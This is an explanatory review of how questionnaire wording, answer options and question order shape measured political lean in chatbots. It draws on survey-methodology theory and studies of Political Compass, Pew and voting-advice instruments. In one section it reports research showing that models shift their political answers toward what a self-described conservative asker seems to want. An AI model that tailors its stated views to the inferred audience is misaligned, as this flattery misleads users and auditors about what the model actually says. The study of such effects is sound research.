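# Question wording, answer options and question order in questionnaires that measure a chatbot's political lean

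## What does a political questionnaire measure when a chatbot answers it?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next and that developers then train further to give helpful answers. Since about the end of 2022, researchers have tried to find out whether these models favour one side in politics. They often give the model a fixed questionnaire designed for people, with a set list of questions, answer options and a scoring rule. They treat the score as a measure of the model's political lean, meaning a consistent tendency of its answers towards one side of a political scale.

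Survey researchers have known since the 1940s that people's answers to a political question depend partly on how the interviewer asks it. A language model computes its output from the exact text it receives, so its answers may well depend on the wording too. A score could therefore reflect the model's lean, the questionnaire, or both. The same uncertainty applies to the gap between a model's answers when it responds first as a Democrat and then as a Republican.

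The scores matter outside research. Reports of a left lean circulate widely in public debate, and people often read them as evidence that developers built political preferences into their products, according to Törnberg and Schimmel's *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026). Voters also use chatbots. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes Sweden's 2026 parliamentary election as the country's first since chatbots became a serious part of everyday life. If the scores came mostly from the questionnaires, much of the public debate would be mistaking effects of the questionnaires for political preferences in the chatbots.

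### The questionnaires

The Political Compass Test (PCT), online since 2001, consists of 62 one-sentence statements, or items, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people" and "all authority should be questioned". In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) count 18 items on personal social values, 14 on the economy, 12 on wider society, 7 on the respondent's country and the world, 6 on sex and 5 on religion. The respondent chooses "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", with no middle option. The website combines the answers, using weights it does not publish, into a position on two axes that run from −10 to +10. The economic axis runs from left to right, and the social axis runs from libertarian (favouring personal freedom over authority) to authoritarian.

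Maxim Lott explains in *Frequently Asked Questions* that the public tracker TrackingAI uses the compass because it is a widely known meme and because its questions have not changed for decades, which makes results easy to compare over time. But Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Navigating the digital spectrum* that some disputes of 2001 may have faded and that newer ones are missing. They add that nothing ties the test's zero point to the views of an average citizen anywhere.

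Voting advice applications avoid the arbitrary zero. These are websites that suggest a party or candidate based on a user's answers to political questions. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) used Smartvote, a Swiss application, with 75 questions on policies such as a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. The options are yes (100 points), rather yes (75), rather no (25) and no (0). Because 184 elected members of parliament from the six main parties had filled in the same questionnaire, Barmettler could place each model among real politicians.

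Public-opinion surveys come with no political score, so researchers compare a model's answers with those of known groups. Törnberg and Schimmel took 1,540 questions from the standing survey panel of the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and checked whether each model's answers were closer to those of Democrats or of Republicans. Pew also runs a political typology quiz built from pairs of opposed statements. When users complained that the quiz made them choose "between two extremes", Pew replied that the forced choice mirrors a real debate in American politics, and that the aim is to learn how a person's values on different subjects relate to one another. That defence is sensible for people, most of whom have at least a slight preference, but it is less clear whether it applies to a language model.

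### How an answer becomes a score

To put a PCT item such as "The rich are too highly taxed" to a chatbot, a researcher writes a prompt, the text that the model receives. Röttger and colleagues opened theirs with "What is your opinion on the following proposition", then gave the statement and the four options. In January 2024 this often produced no usable answer. Four of the ten models they tested never picked an option, and the most compliant, a version of Mistral 7B, picked one for 75.8% of the items. In 95 of the 100 unusable replies the team read, the model stressed that it could not hold an opinion.

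Many researchers therefore add a forced-choice instruction, such as "You have to pick one of the four options. Only answer with the label." Ten of the twelve PCT studies that Röttger and colleagues reviewed used a similar instruction. The reviewers object that an answer a model gives only when forced is poor evidence of a view it holds anyway. Later researchers have mostly accepted this weakness because the PCT cannot score a reply outside its four options. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) told each model that it was answering a standardised political attitude survey for academic research. They allowed four codes, from SA for "strongly agree" to SD for "strongly disagree", and forbade any explanation.

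Researchers have two main ways to read off the answer. Most let the model write its answer and record the text. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the software picks from that distribution. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is; at zero, the software always takes the most likely token. Sakhawat and colleagues ran each questionnaire ten times at a temperature of 0.7.

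Debevc and colleagues skipped the writing. They took the model's raw scores $z_1,\dots,z_4$ for the tokens that stand for the four options and turned them into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1}+e^{z_2}+e^{z_3}+e^{z_4}}$$

Suppose a model answers the tax item with probabilities of 0.20 for "strongly disagree", 0.55 for "disagree", 0.20 for "agree" and 0.05 for "strongly agree". If a simplified scoring rule values these answers at −2, −1, +1 and +2 on the economic axis, the expected score is −0.65. A researcher who instead samples one answer per run would record −1 in a little over half of runs and place the model on the right in a quarter of them. The probability method removes this random variation, but it also discards any probability the model gave to responses outside the four options, including refusals.

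A compromise is to let the model discuss the statement freely and then ask which option fits what it wrote. Debevc and colleagues also tried this, and it shifted the scores systematically, so the scores depend partly on the procedure.

### Default answers and personas

A model's default answers are those it gives when the prompt assigns it no role. A persona is a role that the prompt tells the model to take, such as "an average Republican". Debevc and colleagues used five personas, one for each corner of the compass and one centrist. They placed the persona before the question, either as a bare label or as several sentences describing the role's economic and social principles.

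The persona difference is the gap between a model's answers under two personas, or between its answers under one persona and its default answers. If a model scores −4 on the economic axis by default and +3 when answering as a Republican, the difference is 7 points. This comparison is attractive because both rounds use the same items and options, so any distortion might cancel out.

A prompt can assign the model a persona, as in "Answer as a conservative Republican", or describe the person asking, as in "As a conservative Republican, I want your view". The second kind leaves the model in its default role and adds information about its reader.

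### The usual result

Sakhawat and colleagues tested 26 models available in late 2025, and 25 scored in the libertarian-left quarter of the compass. The exception, Cohere's Command R, was left of centre economically and slightly authoritarian socially. Scores within the libertarian-left quarter varied widely. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged −6.5 on the economic axis and −7.8 on the social one, while xAI's Grok 4 was nearly at the economic centre (−0.4) but strongly libertarian (−5.8).

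Newer models look much the same. *Левые, либертарианцы, противники евгеники* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes an informal test of 16 models, including Claude Fable and Grok 4.5, by the small laboratory Unslop.run. Each model took the standard PCT 30 times. Fifteen of the models were left-libertarian in every run. Grok 4.5's average was slightly left of the economic centre, but almost none of its runs scored near that average. In about half of them it gave consistently pro-market answers, and in the rest it scored on the left like the other models.

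### How a question can shape its answer

The Pew Research Center notes in its guidance that questionnaires are difficult to design, partly because surveyors can ask the same thing in different ways and earlier questions may influence later answers. Pollsters who track opinion over the years therefore try to keep a question's wording and position the same.

A wording effect is a change in answers caused by phrasing the same question differently. More people might support "opening the high street to pedestrians" than "closing the high street to cars", although both phrases describe the same policy. A response-option effect is a change caused by the number, order, labels or absence of answer options. If the only options are that fuel tax should go up or down, everyone has to take a side, but many will choose "stay as it is" if that option is added. A question-order effect is a change in the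 answer to one question caused by the questions before it. People who have just said that nurses deserve better pay may be more willing to accept a tax rise in the next question.

The standard way to detect such effects is a split-ballot experiment, in which two randomly chosen halves of a sample get different versions of a question. Suppose 62% of the 500 people who read the "opening" version support the plan, but only 48% of the 500 who read the "closing" version do. Because the halves were chosen at random, they should hold nearly the same opinions. The difference between groups of this size has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so a 14-point gap is far too big to be luck and must come from the wording. The experiment can't show which figure is the true level of support, and there may be no true level.

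Kamoen, Van de Pol and colleagues (2018), in *I Don't Know. The Effect of Question Polarity on No-opinion Answers*, compared positive and negative versions of the questions in a municipal voting advice application, using 41,505 visitors, to see whether negative versions draw more no-opinion answers. This comparison is easier with a chatbot because the researcher can put both versions to the same model in separate conversations, so that neither answer affects the other.

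### Consistent answers can still mislead

A questionnaire is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. Many chatbots do well on reliability. In an audit of 26 models by Sakhawat and colleagues, four models had the same score on the economic axis in all ten runs of an identical prompt, and none had a standard deviation above 0.9 points.

Repetition cannot do more than that, for a simple reason. Write the score from run $r$ as

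$$\text{score}_r = L + B + \varepsilon_r$$

where $L$ is the model's lean, $B$ is the push from this particular prompt and $\varepsilon_r$ is the luck of the draw. Averaging $n$ runs shrinks the luck in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. It leaves $B$ exactly where it was, because every run contains the same prompt. If the lean is −1, the prompt adds −2 and single runs scatter by 0.5, then 100 repetitions give −3 with a standard error of 0.05. The result is precise and wrong by two points. Only a change of prompt can expose the error.

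Törnberg and Schimmel found that, under a plain prompt, all six models they tested leaned left on the PCT and two Pew instruments. They then added a sentence in which the person asking claimed to be a conservative Republican. GPT-5's average on the PCT items, on a scale from −2 to +2, went from −1.07 to +0.47, and five of the six models moved to the right of centre. When the person claimed to be a progressive Democrat instead, the answers changed little. When asked to guess who had sent the plain prompt, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of replies. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that the left lean under the plain prompt is real, but deny that it is a fixed property of the model, since the models may be partly adapting their answers to the sort of person who gives out questionnaires.

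A scale may also measure something other than what it is meant to. Sakhawat and colleagues gave the same models both the Political Compass Test (PCT) and SapplyValues, which scores attitudes to authority separately from cultural progressivism. The economic axes of the two tests agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.91. The PCT's social axis is meant to measure attitudes to authority, but its correlation was 0.03 with the SapplyValues authority scale and 0.72 with the progressivism scale. A chatbot scored as "libertarian" may therefore hold progressive cultural views without opposing authority. Scores near zero are also ambiguous. Debevc and colleagues warn that a small model that answers at random ends up near the centre of the compass and looks like a moderate.

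Even a sound questionnaire score may not predict what a model does elsewhere. On Smartvote, Barmettler's models agreed most with the Swiss left. Barmettler then gave leading models the official summaries of 48 real referendums and told them to vote yes or no. Across the eight models compared, agreement peaked around the centre and centre-right parties, and a model's Smartvote position did not predict the direction of its votes. The size of the shift is uncertain because eight models are few and a yes-or-no ballot is coarser than a four-point scale. But the Swedish study found a similar pattern. The team led by Chalmers University of Technology set six models 77 kinds of writing task on 107 political issues and compared about 148,000 texts with the parties' positions. Five of the models usually came out near the middle of Swedish politics, while Grok departed from it on migration, crime and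 gender. Some of the contrast with the PCT may come from different reference points, since the middle of Swedish politics may not be near the zero point of a test written in 2001.

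## Why do people's answers depend on the question, and should a model's?

Survey researchers have four main explanations for why people's answers change with the question: the mental steps that answering takes, the wish to save effort, mixed feelings about most issues, and the ordinary rules of conversation. A language model shares some of these features and lacks others, so whether a chatbot should show the same effects depends on which explanation accounts for them.

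### The steps of answering

*Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (Tourangeau and Rasinski, 1988) describes four steps in answering an attitude question. The respondent interprets the question, retrieves relevant beliefs and feelings, combines them into a judgement, and picks the option that fits it. *The psychology of survey response* (Tourangeau, Rips and Rasinski, 2000) gives a book-length account that also covers other types of survey question.

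Earlier questions can affect every step of answering a later one. They may suggest what an unclear term means, bring certain beliefs to mind, set a standard of comparison, or make people want to sound consistent. Tourangeau and Rasinski asked people about the Monetary Control Bill, an obscure measure before the US Congress. The bill was favoured by 27.5% of people who had just answered a block of questions about inflation, compared with 12.5% of those who had answered unrelated questions. Many people had apparently taken it for an anti-inflation measure. Clearer wording removed the effect for another unfamiliar issue, which suggests that the effect arose when people interpreted the question.

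A language model may not go through the same four steps, but it has comparable work to do. It interprets each word in light of the surrounding text, so a block of inflation questions should affect how it reads an unclear bill too. The effect should vanish if the researcher asks about the bill in a new conversation. The model also does something like retrieval, because the words in a prompt make it more likely to produce ideas that appeared near those words in its training text.

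It is unclear how much knowledge this takes. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) compared how well three models and two simple baselines predicted people's missing answers from their known ones. The baselines used only the similarity in meaning between questions. The models generally did better, but in one part of the test the baselines matched them when only about 20% of the answers were known, so some human-like answers may need little more than associations between questions.

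People and models differ most in the last step. A person who disagrees only has to tick a box, but a model has to give a high probability to a particular token, such as "B" or "disagree", and that probability may depend on the letter or word as well as on the opinion it stands for. Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, also describes how respondents discard a question's words once they have understood it and keep their interpretation. A model keeps working from the exact tokens, so typos and label changes that people overlook could change its answer.

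### Saving effort

Answering carefully is hard work, and many respondents have little reason to do it. Krosnick's *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures* (1991) proposed that some of them settle for an answer that is good enough, which survey researchers call satisficing. In the weak form, people go through all four steps of answering carelessly. In the strong form, they skip retrieval and judgement and choose an easy response, such as agreeing with the statement or saying "don't know". Krosnick expects more satisficing when the question is difficult, the respondent is less able, or motivation is low.

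This explanation predicts the direction of some effects. People reading a list should favour the options near the top, because they consider those first and may stop at the first reasonable one. People hearing a list should more often favour the last options, which are still fresh in memory. The studies Krosnick reviewed of lists without a natural scale fit this well, since any order effect from written presentation favoured the early options. Order effects were also generally stronger among people with weaker cognitive skills.

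A language model doesn't get tired or bored, so the sixtieth item of the PCT should not get a more careless answer because fifty-nine came before it. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer and spend more computation on some questions than on others, but not to finish the questionnaire sooner. If the answer to an item does change when others come before it, the likely cause is the earlier text in the conversation. A researcher can check by asking the item on its own.

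A model might still have picked up the effects of human satisficing from its training text, though ordinary writing seldom contains the comparisons of many answers to different versions of a questionnaire that reveal order effects. Academic papers do describe these effects, so a model may have learned about them. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites research in which simulations with language models predicted the results of survey experiments about as well as human forecasters did. But a model that can predict that people will favour the top of a list won't necessarily favour it when answering a questionnaire itself.

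Satisficing therefore gives no reason to expect a model to favour the first option. A model might still favour it because it is labelled "A", or might favour the last option instead. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content, is harder to predict. Agreeing saves a model no effort, but developers train chatbots to be helpful, and that training may reward agreement.

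### Mixed considerations

Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, argue that most people hold a mixture of "considerations", reasons for favouring one side or the other, rather than a ready-made opinion on each issue. When an interviewer asks a question, people average the considerations that come to mind. Those they have thought about recently are more likely to come to mind.

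The theory was meant to explain why people's answers change. When interviewers asked the same people the same two political questions six months apart, only 45% to 55% gave the same answer, and about 30% would have done so by chance. One teacher wanted more government spending in May because schools were in crisis. In June the teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and did not mention schools. In a 1987 study, interviewers asked people to talk through an issue before answering, and roughly 75% showed some ambivalence.

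A model's training text contains arguments from both sides of most political disputes, so it has opposing considerations to draw on. In people, chance affects which considerations come to mind, but when a model answers with a single token, chance affects only which token the software picks. Chance plays a larger part if the model writes a paragraph first, because an early sentence about schools can steer the rest of the answer, much as it did for the teacher.

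Mixed considerations also suggest which items should be easiest to move. Let $\theta$ be the difference between a model's raw scores for "agree" and "disagree", and suppose a new wording adds a push $\delta$. With only these two options, the probability of agreeing is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta+\delta)}}$$

On a logistic curve, adding 0.5 to the log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 62%, but one of 95% only to 97%. Wording should therefore matter most on items where the model's probability of choosing an answer is near 50%. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, uses a similar curve and warns that a model can look robust just because its probabilities are already close to 0% or 100%.

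### The rules of conversation

In conversation, people expect each other to be informative, truthful, relevant and clear, expectations that the philosopher Paul Grice set out as maxims. Schwarz (1993), in *Judgement in a Social Context*, argues that respondents apply these maxims to questionnaires. They assume the researcher put everything on the page for a reason, and use it to work out what a question means.

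Schwarz and two colleagues asked German students about an "educational contribution" without explaining what it was. The students liked the idea better after a question about Swedish state support for students than after one about American tuition fees. The numbers on a rating scale can also affect answers. When German adults rated their success in life from 0 to 10, 34% chose one of the six lowest points, but only 13% did on a scale from −5 to +5 with the same labels. People took "not at all successful" to mean a lack of success next to 0, but failure next to −5.

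Researchers still dispute parts of this literature. Replication Index, a website that examines psychological research, argues that the evidence for strong context effects on reports of life satisfaction is weak and selectively cited. The two experiments above concern the meaning of vague terms, and it is easier to see why context would affect that.

Of the four explanations, this one applies most easily to models. Schaeffer and Presser (2003) observe that people learn such norms in other situations and bring them into the interview. A model learned from text by people who were mostly following the same norms, and its developers then trained it to work out what users want. It should therefore interpret vague terms in context and often accept what a question assumes.

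The effects should also depend on who seems to be asking. In experiments that Schwarz describes, misleading questions about a car accident distorted people's memories when the questions came from the researcher, but not when they came from the defendant's lawyer. Törnberg and Schimmel found that chatbots gave more right-leaning answers to a self-described conservative, which fits this explanation better than it fits fatigue or carelessness.

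### The first direct test

In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University (2023) tested whether models show the biases that survey researchers know from people. They took opinion questions from the Pew panel and wrote a changed version of each. Of the 2,578 resulting question pairs, 739 tested five human biases. The theories give more reason to expect some of these biases in a model than others.

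| Change to the question | Pairs | What people tend to do | Reason to expect it in a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiescence: a choice between two views becomes a yes-or-no question suggesting the first | 176 | Agree with the suggestion | Helpfulness training may reward agreement |
| Allow/forbid: "allow" becomes "forbid" | 40 | Hesitate to "forbid" what they would "not allow" | "Forbid" sounds harsher in human text too |
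| Response order: the options appear in reverse | 271 | Favour the top of a written list | None from effort; position or letters could push either way |
| Opinion floating: "don't know" joins the options | 126 | Choose the middle option less often | The new option takes some of the probability |
| Odd/even scale: the middle option disappears | 126 | Move to the mild options on either side | The middle option's probability has to go somewhere |

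The other 1,839 pairs were controls, which used the same questions with typos, swapped letters, or words whose inner letters were scrambled. Such changes should not alter people's answers, so a model that reacts to them is not behaving like a human respondent. The team did not give the altered questions to people but relied on earlier research, including work on how people recognise words with misplaced letters.

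Tjuatja and colleagues tested nine models: three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, the chat versions of all three, a model called Solar that was built on the largest, and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They drew 50 answers from each model for every question. For each pair they calculated a difference, $\Delta$, in how often the model chose the relevant option. If 40% of the answers to the original question said that the country was more united, and 55% said "yes" when the new version suggested this, $\Delta$ was +15. They then averaged over all $n$ questions for a bias and tested whether the average differed from zero:

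$$t=\frac{\bar\Delta}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the differences across questions. A large $t$ means the questions moved in the same direction too consistently for chance to be a good explanation. But the test can miss large effects that cancel out. If half the questions move up by 20 points and half move down by 20, the average is zero even though every answer depends heavily on the wording.

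The next table gives the average changes. Some exceed 50, so they must be percentage points, not counts out of 50 answers. A positive number is meant to indicate the human pattern, and brackets mark results that did not differ significantly from zero.

| Model | Acquiescence | Allow/forbid | Response order | Opinion floating | Odd/even scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | +1.9 | −60.4 | +24.9 | +4.3 | (+1.1) |
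| Llama 2 13B | −11.9 | −55.1 | +45.8 | +4.1 | −3.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | +7.3 | −42.2 | +5.1 | +2.4 | +12.2 |
| Llama 2 7B chat | (+1.1) | (−7.1) | −9.8 | (−1.3) | +20.1 |
| Llama 2 13B chat | (+1.9) | (−7.3) | −9.3 | (−0.2) | +21.3 |
| Llama 2 70B chat | +11.1 | (+4.0) | (−0.5) | +1.6 | +26.5 |
| Solar | +18.5 | (+6.8) | −9.7 | +1.9 | +17.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +5.5 | +25.3 | (−2.7) | −11.9 | +25.0 |
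| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | +6.5 | (+8.6) | −11.1 | (+0.1) | (+2.0) |

No model followed the human pattern on all five biases. Llama 2 70B came closest with four, but its answers shifted strongly in the opposite direction from people's on "forbid". Larger models were not consistently more human-like than smaller ones. All nine models also reacted to at least some of the controls. Scrambling the inner letters of words moved GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to the acquiescence questions by almost 29 points, about five times as much as the change meant to produce acquiescence.

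Some of these results are less informative than they look. Removing the middle option forces anyone who would have chosen it to pick another, so almost any respondent would show a positive odd/even effect. The large negative results for "forbid" may have little to do with the word, because "yes" was always option A and a model that always picked A would score −100. The paired questions also didn't always match in content. In one printed example, the original is about advertisers using facial recognition, while the changed version is about employers using it. It's also hard to see why a positive result from the response-order formula would mean a preference for the top of the list, so the size of that effect is safer to use than its sign.

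### What further training changed

A base model has only learned to predict text. Meta made the Llama 2 chat models by training the base models on example instructions and then using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which makes answers that human raters prefer more likely. Comparing the two versions shows roughly how this extra training changed the way answers depend on the question.

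The chat models reacted less than the base models to changes in wording. On "forbid", the average change was between −42 and −60 points in the base models and between −7 and +4 in the chat models, which is too small to tell from zero with 40 questions. But the chat models reacted more to the meaningless changes used as controls. In 29 comparisons, a control had a significant effect on both the base and chat versions of a model. The effect on the chat version was larger in 23 of these, and 81% larger on average. Solar had instruction training but no RLHF, and its results showed no clear pattern that would separate the effects of the two.

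The researchers also checked whether models changed their answers more on questions where their original answers were divided, as the logistic curve above would suggest. They reported no such link in seven of the nine models. The correlation between uncertainty and the size of the change ranged from −0.85 to +0.59 across models and biases. The most negative figure came from Llama 2 7B on response order, where answers changed more when the model seemed more certain. A model that confidently picks the same letter, whatever answer it stands for, would produce this result.

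Tjuatja and colleagues say that people are less affected by how a question is asked when they are confident of their opinions, and they count the lack of this link in models as another difference from people. But Krosnick reports a study in which response-order effects were no stronger among people who were less certain, so a model without the link is not necessarily unlike people.

### What later studies confirm and revise

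In the 2023 study, six of the nine models moved significantly in the human direction on acquiescence, though some only slightly. Later summaries sometimes overstate how much the models differed from people. *Probable but Not Valid*, for example, describes the study as showing that models lack human-like response biases, including acquiescence.

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, points out that Tjuatja and colleagues' questions used phrases such as "wouldn't you agree", to which a "yes" can be ambiguous. Braun tested five newer models with plainer questions about mostly legal texts. In English, the models leaned towards the word "no", usually even when "no" meant agreement, so the bias was towards the word rather than towards disagreement. Braun found no such pattern in German or Polish.

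The lean towards "no" is not universal either. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, gave 29 models logic questions with a correct answer, such as whether something that is probably true might be true. Most of the models favoured one answer regardless of the logic, some "yes" and others "no".

Huang's study extends the evidence to newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Luna. It ran about 1.35 million trials on moral dilemmas, using ten models in 23 configurations, and varied the phrasing, the order and the labels of the options separately. Every configuration showed at least one bias from the form of the answer. Neither newer nor larger models were consistently less biased, which supports the 2023 finding about size. Huang also shows that simple question pairs are hard to interpret, because a changed answer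 to a reversed question may come from the word "yes", its position, or a tendency to approve whatever the question proposes. The 2023 acquiescence and "forbid" results are hard to interpret for the same reason.

The order of the options still affects the answers of some later models. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found that reversing the options moved the average answer of a small Microsoft model by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect appeared whether the researchers assigned personas in the prompt or through further training, so it probably came from the underlying model.

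### Why human corrections do not carry over

A pollster who knows how far a question form usually shifts people's answers can subtract the shift. It is tempting to do the same for a chatbot. In the notation of the previous section, the questionnaire adds a push $B$ to the lean $L$. Subtracting the human push from a model's score gives

$$L+B_{\text{model}}-B_{\text{human}}$$

which equals the lean only if the two pushes are the same. If they have opposite signs, the correction makes matters worse. Krosnick's estimate of human acquiescence, as Braun cites it, is around 10%. Suppose a model would agree with half of a set of statements under neutral wording, but a pull towards "no" lowers this to 42%. Taking off another 10 points for acquiescence gives 32%, so an error of 8 points has become one of 18.

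A correction that works for one group of people may not work for another. *Measurement*, a review of ageing and self-reports, explains that context effects change as people's memory and thinking change with age. A gap between younger and older respondents may therefore reflect different attitudes, different ways of answering, or both. A gap between two chatbots' scores is ambiguous in the same way. A correction worked out for Llama 2 70B would not suit even its chat version, because the "forbid" effect was −42 points in one and close to zero in the other.

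Researchers can instead estimate how much wording and layout shift each model's answers by varying the questions in their own test. Once they remove that effect, little of a model's apparent political lean may remain. *Probable but Not Valid* cites work in which adjusting for the order and labels of the options moved models' survey answers towards an even split across the options. If a model's answers to the Political Compass Test (PCT) ended up near 25% for each of the four options after such an adjustment, its original score would mostly have reflected how the options were ordered and labelled.

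## How much does rewording change the measured lean?

In an experiment published in 1941, Donald Rugg asked one group of Americans whether the government should allow public speeches against democracy, and another group whether it should forbid them. The share who said "no" to "forbid" was 21 percentage points higher than the share who said "yes" to "allow", although both answers would permit the speeches. Rugg thought that "forbid" made the threat to civil liberties more obvious, according to Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*, a textbook summary of the experiment.

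Many researchers, including Schuman and Presser, have since tried the two verbs on other questions. Holleman (1999) combined the results of many such experiments in a meta-analysis and found a large average effect in the same direction as Rugg's, but also wide variation and some reversals. In *Positive, negative, and bipolar questions*, Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh (2013) likewise conclude that the results differ widely between questions and between studies, and that the effect does not always appear. A pollster can therefore guess which way "forbid" will shift the answers to a new question, but not the size of the shift.

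The verb may change people's answers without changing their opinions. *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* describes experiments in which people with similar attitudes gave different answers depending on the verb. Someone with mild views might say "no" to both questions because "yes" to either would sound too strong.

The word "welfare" has an even larger effect. Smith, in *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter* (1987), compared two wordings of a question about public spending in the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. In 1985, 64.7% of people said the country spent too little on "assistance to the poor", but only 19.3% said so about "welfare". Across several surveys going back to 1968, the gap averaged 39 points.

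Smith tested two explanations for the gap. Support for welfare spending followed racial attitudes about as closely as support for helping the poor did, which counts against the idea that "welfare" is a code word for race. But people who opposed more spending on welfare tended to say their taxes were too high, while people who opposed more spending on the poor were slightly less likely to say so. Smith concluded that "welfare" also made people think of waste and bureaucracy.

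### Same meaning or loaded term?

A person can consistently want more help for the poor and less welfare, because welfare is one way of helping the poor and may be a bad one. The two questions overlap but differ slightly in meaning. It's harder to think of a reason why anyone's politics should depend on whether a question begins with "What is your opinion on" or "What is your view on".

If a paraphrase that keeps the meaning changes the score, the change is measurement error, whereas a chatbot that scores differently after a politically loaded term is swapped in may be responding to something real, such as what the term implies about the subject or the person asking. But the score then depends on whose vocabulary the questionnaire uses, and a researcher who tries only one vocabulary can't tell how much the choice matters.

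### Changing only the lead-in

The mildest rewording changes only the sentence that introduces the political statement. Röttger and colleagues wrote ten versions of this sentence for the PCT and kept the rest of the prompt, including the 62 statements, the same. They tested the two models that had been most willing to pick an option, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, at a temperature of zero.

Mistral scored −3.6 on the economic axis and −5.2 on the social axis when the prompt asked for its "perspective", and −6.0 and −3.5 when the prompt asked how it "perceived" each statement. GPT-3.5 moved from −1.5 and −1.9 to −3.2 and −4.4 when the prompt said "state your opinion" instead of asking how it perceived the statement. Each model's two positions are about 3 points apart on the compass, farther than the test's website placed Joe Biden from Donald Trump in 2020. Both models stayed in the libertarian-left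 quarter with all ten lead-ins, so the experiment gives more reason to doubt their exact positions than the quarter they fall in.

Rewording the prompt reversed some answers. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when the prompt asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when it asked for its "view". It contradicted itself this way on 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral on 14. A temperature of zero exaggerates these reversals, because a model whose probability of agreeing falls from 51% to 49% switches from always agreeing to always disagreeing.

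Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, tried the same ten lead-ins on four other small models, from the Llama, Mistral, Falcon and Gemma families. They combined each lead-in with eight settings for how the model picks words, including two temperatures. They used analysis of variance (ANOVA) to check whether scores differed more between groups than expected from the scatter within groups. The lead-in had a clear effect on the economic scores and a less consistent one on the social scores. The word-picking settings had hardly any effect. On 8 Values, a similar test with four axes, the lead-in affected every axis in every model.

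Kamal and colleagues also trained copies of each model on extra text, which brought the total to almost 2,700 completed tests. With that many tests, even a small effect can be statistically clear. A rough calculation from their published statistics suggests that the lead-in accounted for between 6% and 23% of the variation in a model's economic scores that remained after allowing for the extra training. Training on neutral text shifted the scores about as often as training on political text did, which suggests that a PCT score reflects a good deal besides a model's political views.

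Kamal and colleagues first wrote that people do not change their answers when the same question is framed differently, but the experiments on "forbid" seem to contradict this. In the published version, they limit the claim to trivial changes, such as replacing "answer this question" with "state your opinion". The narrower claim is plausible, but their experiments did not include any people.

### Rewording the statements

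In *Beyond Prompt Brittleness* (2024), Ceron, Falk and colleagues tested whether models answer differently when the statement itself is reworded, which varying the lead-in can't show. They used 239 policy statements from voting advice applications in seven European countries. ChatGPT wrote three paraphrases of each statement, and native speakers checked a sample. The researchers gave English versions to six models, using six different instructions, and drew 30 answers to every prompt.

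They measured agreement between the original and the paraphrase with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sets of answers match only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they match perfectly. If a model supports half of the statements, a kappa of 0.60 means that about 80% of its answers stay the same, and a kappa of 0.90 means about 95%. Five of the models scored between 0.52 and 0.66. The largest, Llama 2 70B, scored much higher, at 0.89. Six students who answered a sample of 50 statements scored 0.90, though six people are a small sample for a human benchmark.

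The wording of the instructions also affected the answers. Some instructions were questions, such as "Do you agree or disagree?", while others were requests to classify the statement as, for example, "favorable" or "detrimental". GPT-3.5's answers stayed on the same side under all six instructions for 82.8% of the statements, compared with 74.8% for Llama 2 70B and only 35.9% for the smallest Llama model.

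Ceron and colleagues then removed every statement on which a model had failed any of their tests, which also included reversed statements and swapped answer labels. On the remaining statements, all six models still agreed more with left-leaning parties than with right-leaning ones, though the researchers consider this reliable only for the two largest. The larger models favoured a bigger welfare state and a liberal society, but they also favoured law-and-order policies and took no clear side on migration. Because the filter keeps the issues on which a model is most consistent, these results describe only those issues.

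### Partisan terms and premises

In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) studied loaded terms by testing ten models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, on ten disputed topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. They wrote two versions of each question that differed only in the words opposing camps tend to use, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". In a second experiment, they changed the premise as well. A question about immigration might mention pressure on public services in one version and economic growth in the other.

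The models answered on a five-point scale and also in free text, which three of the ten models scored on the same scale. The researchers subtracted the average score under one side's wording from the average under the other's, so a positive number means the answers moved towards the side whose wording the question used. The difference averaged 0.74 points for terms and 1.14 for premises, out of a possible four. The effect of terms was positive in every model and both formats.

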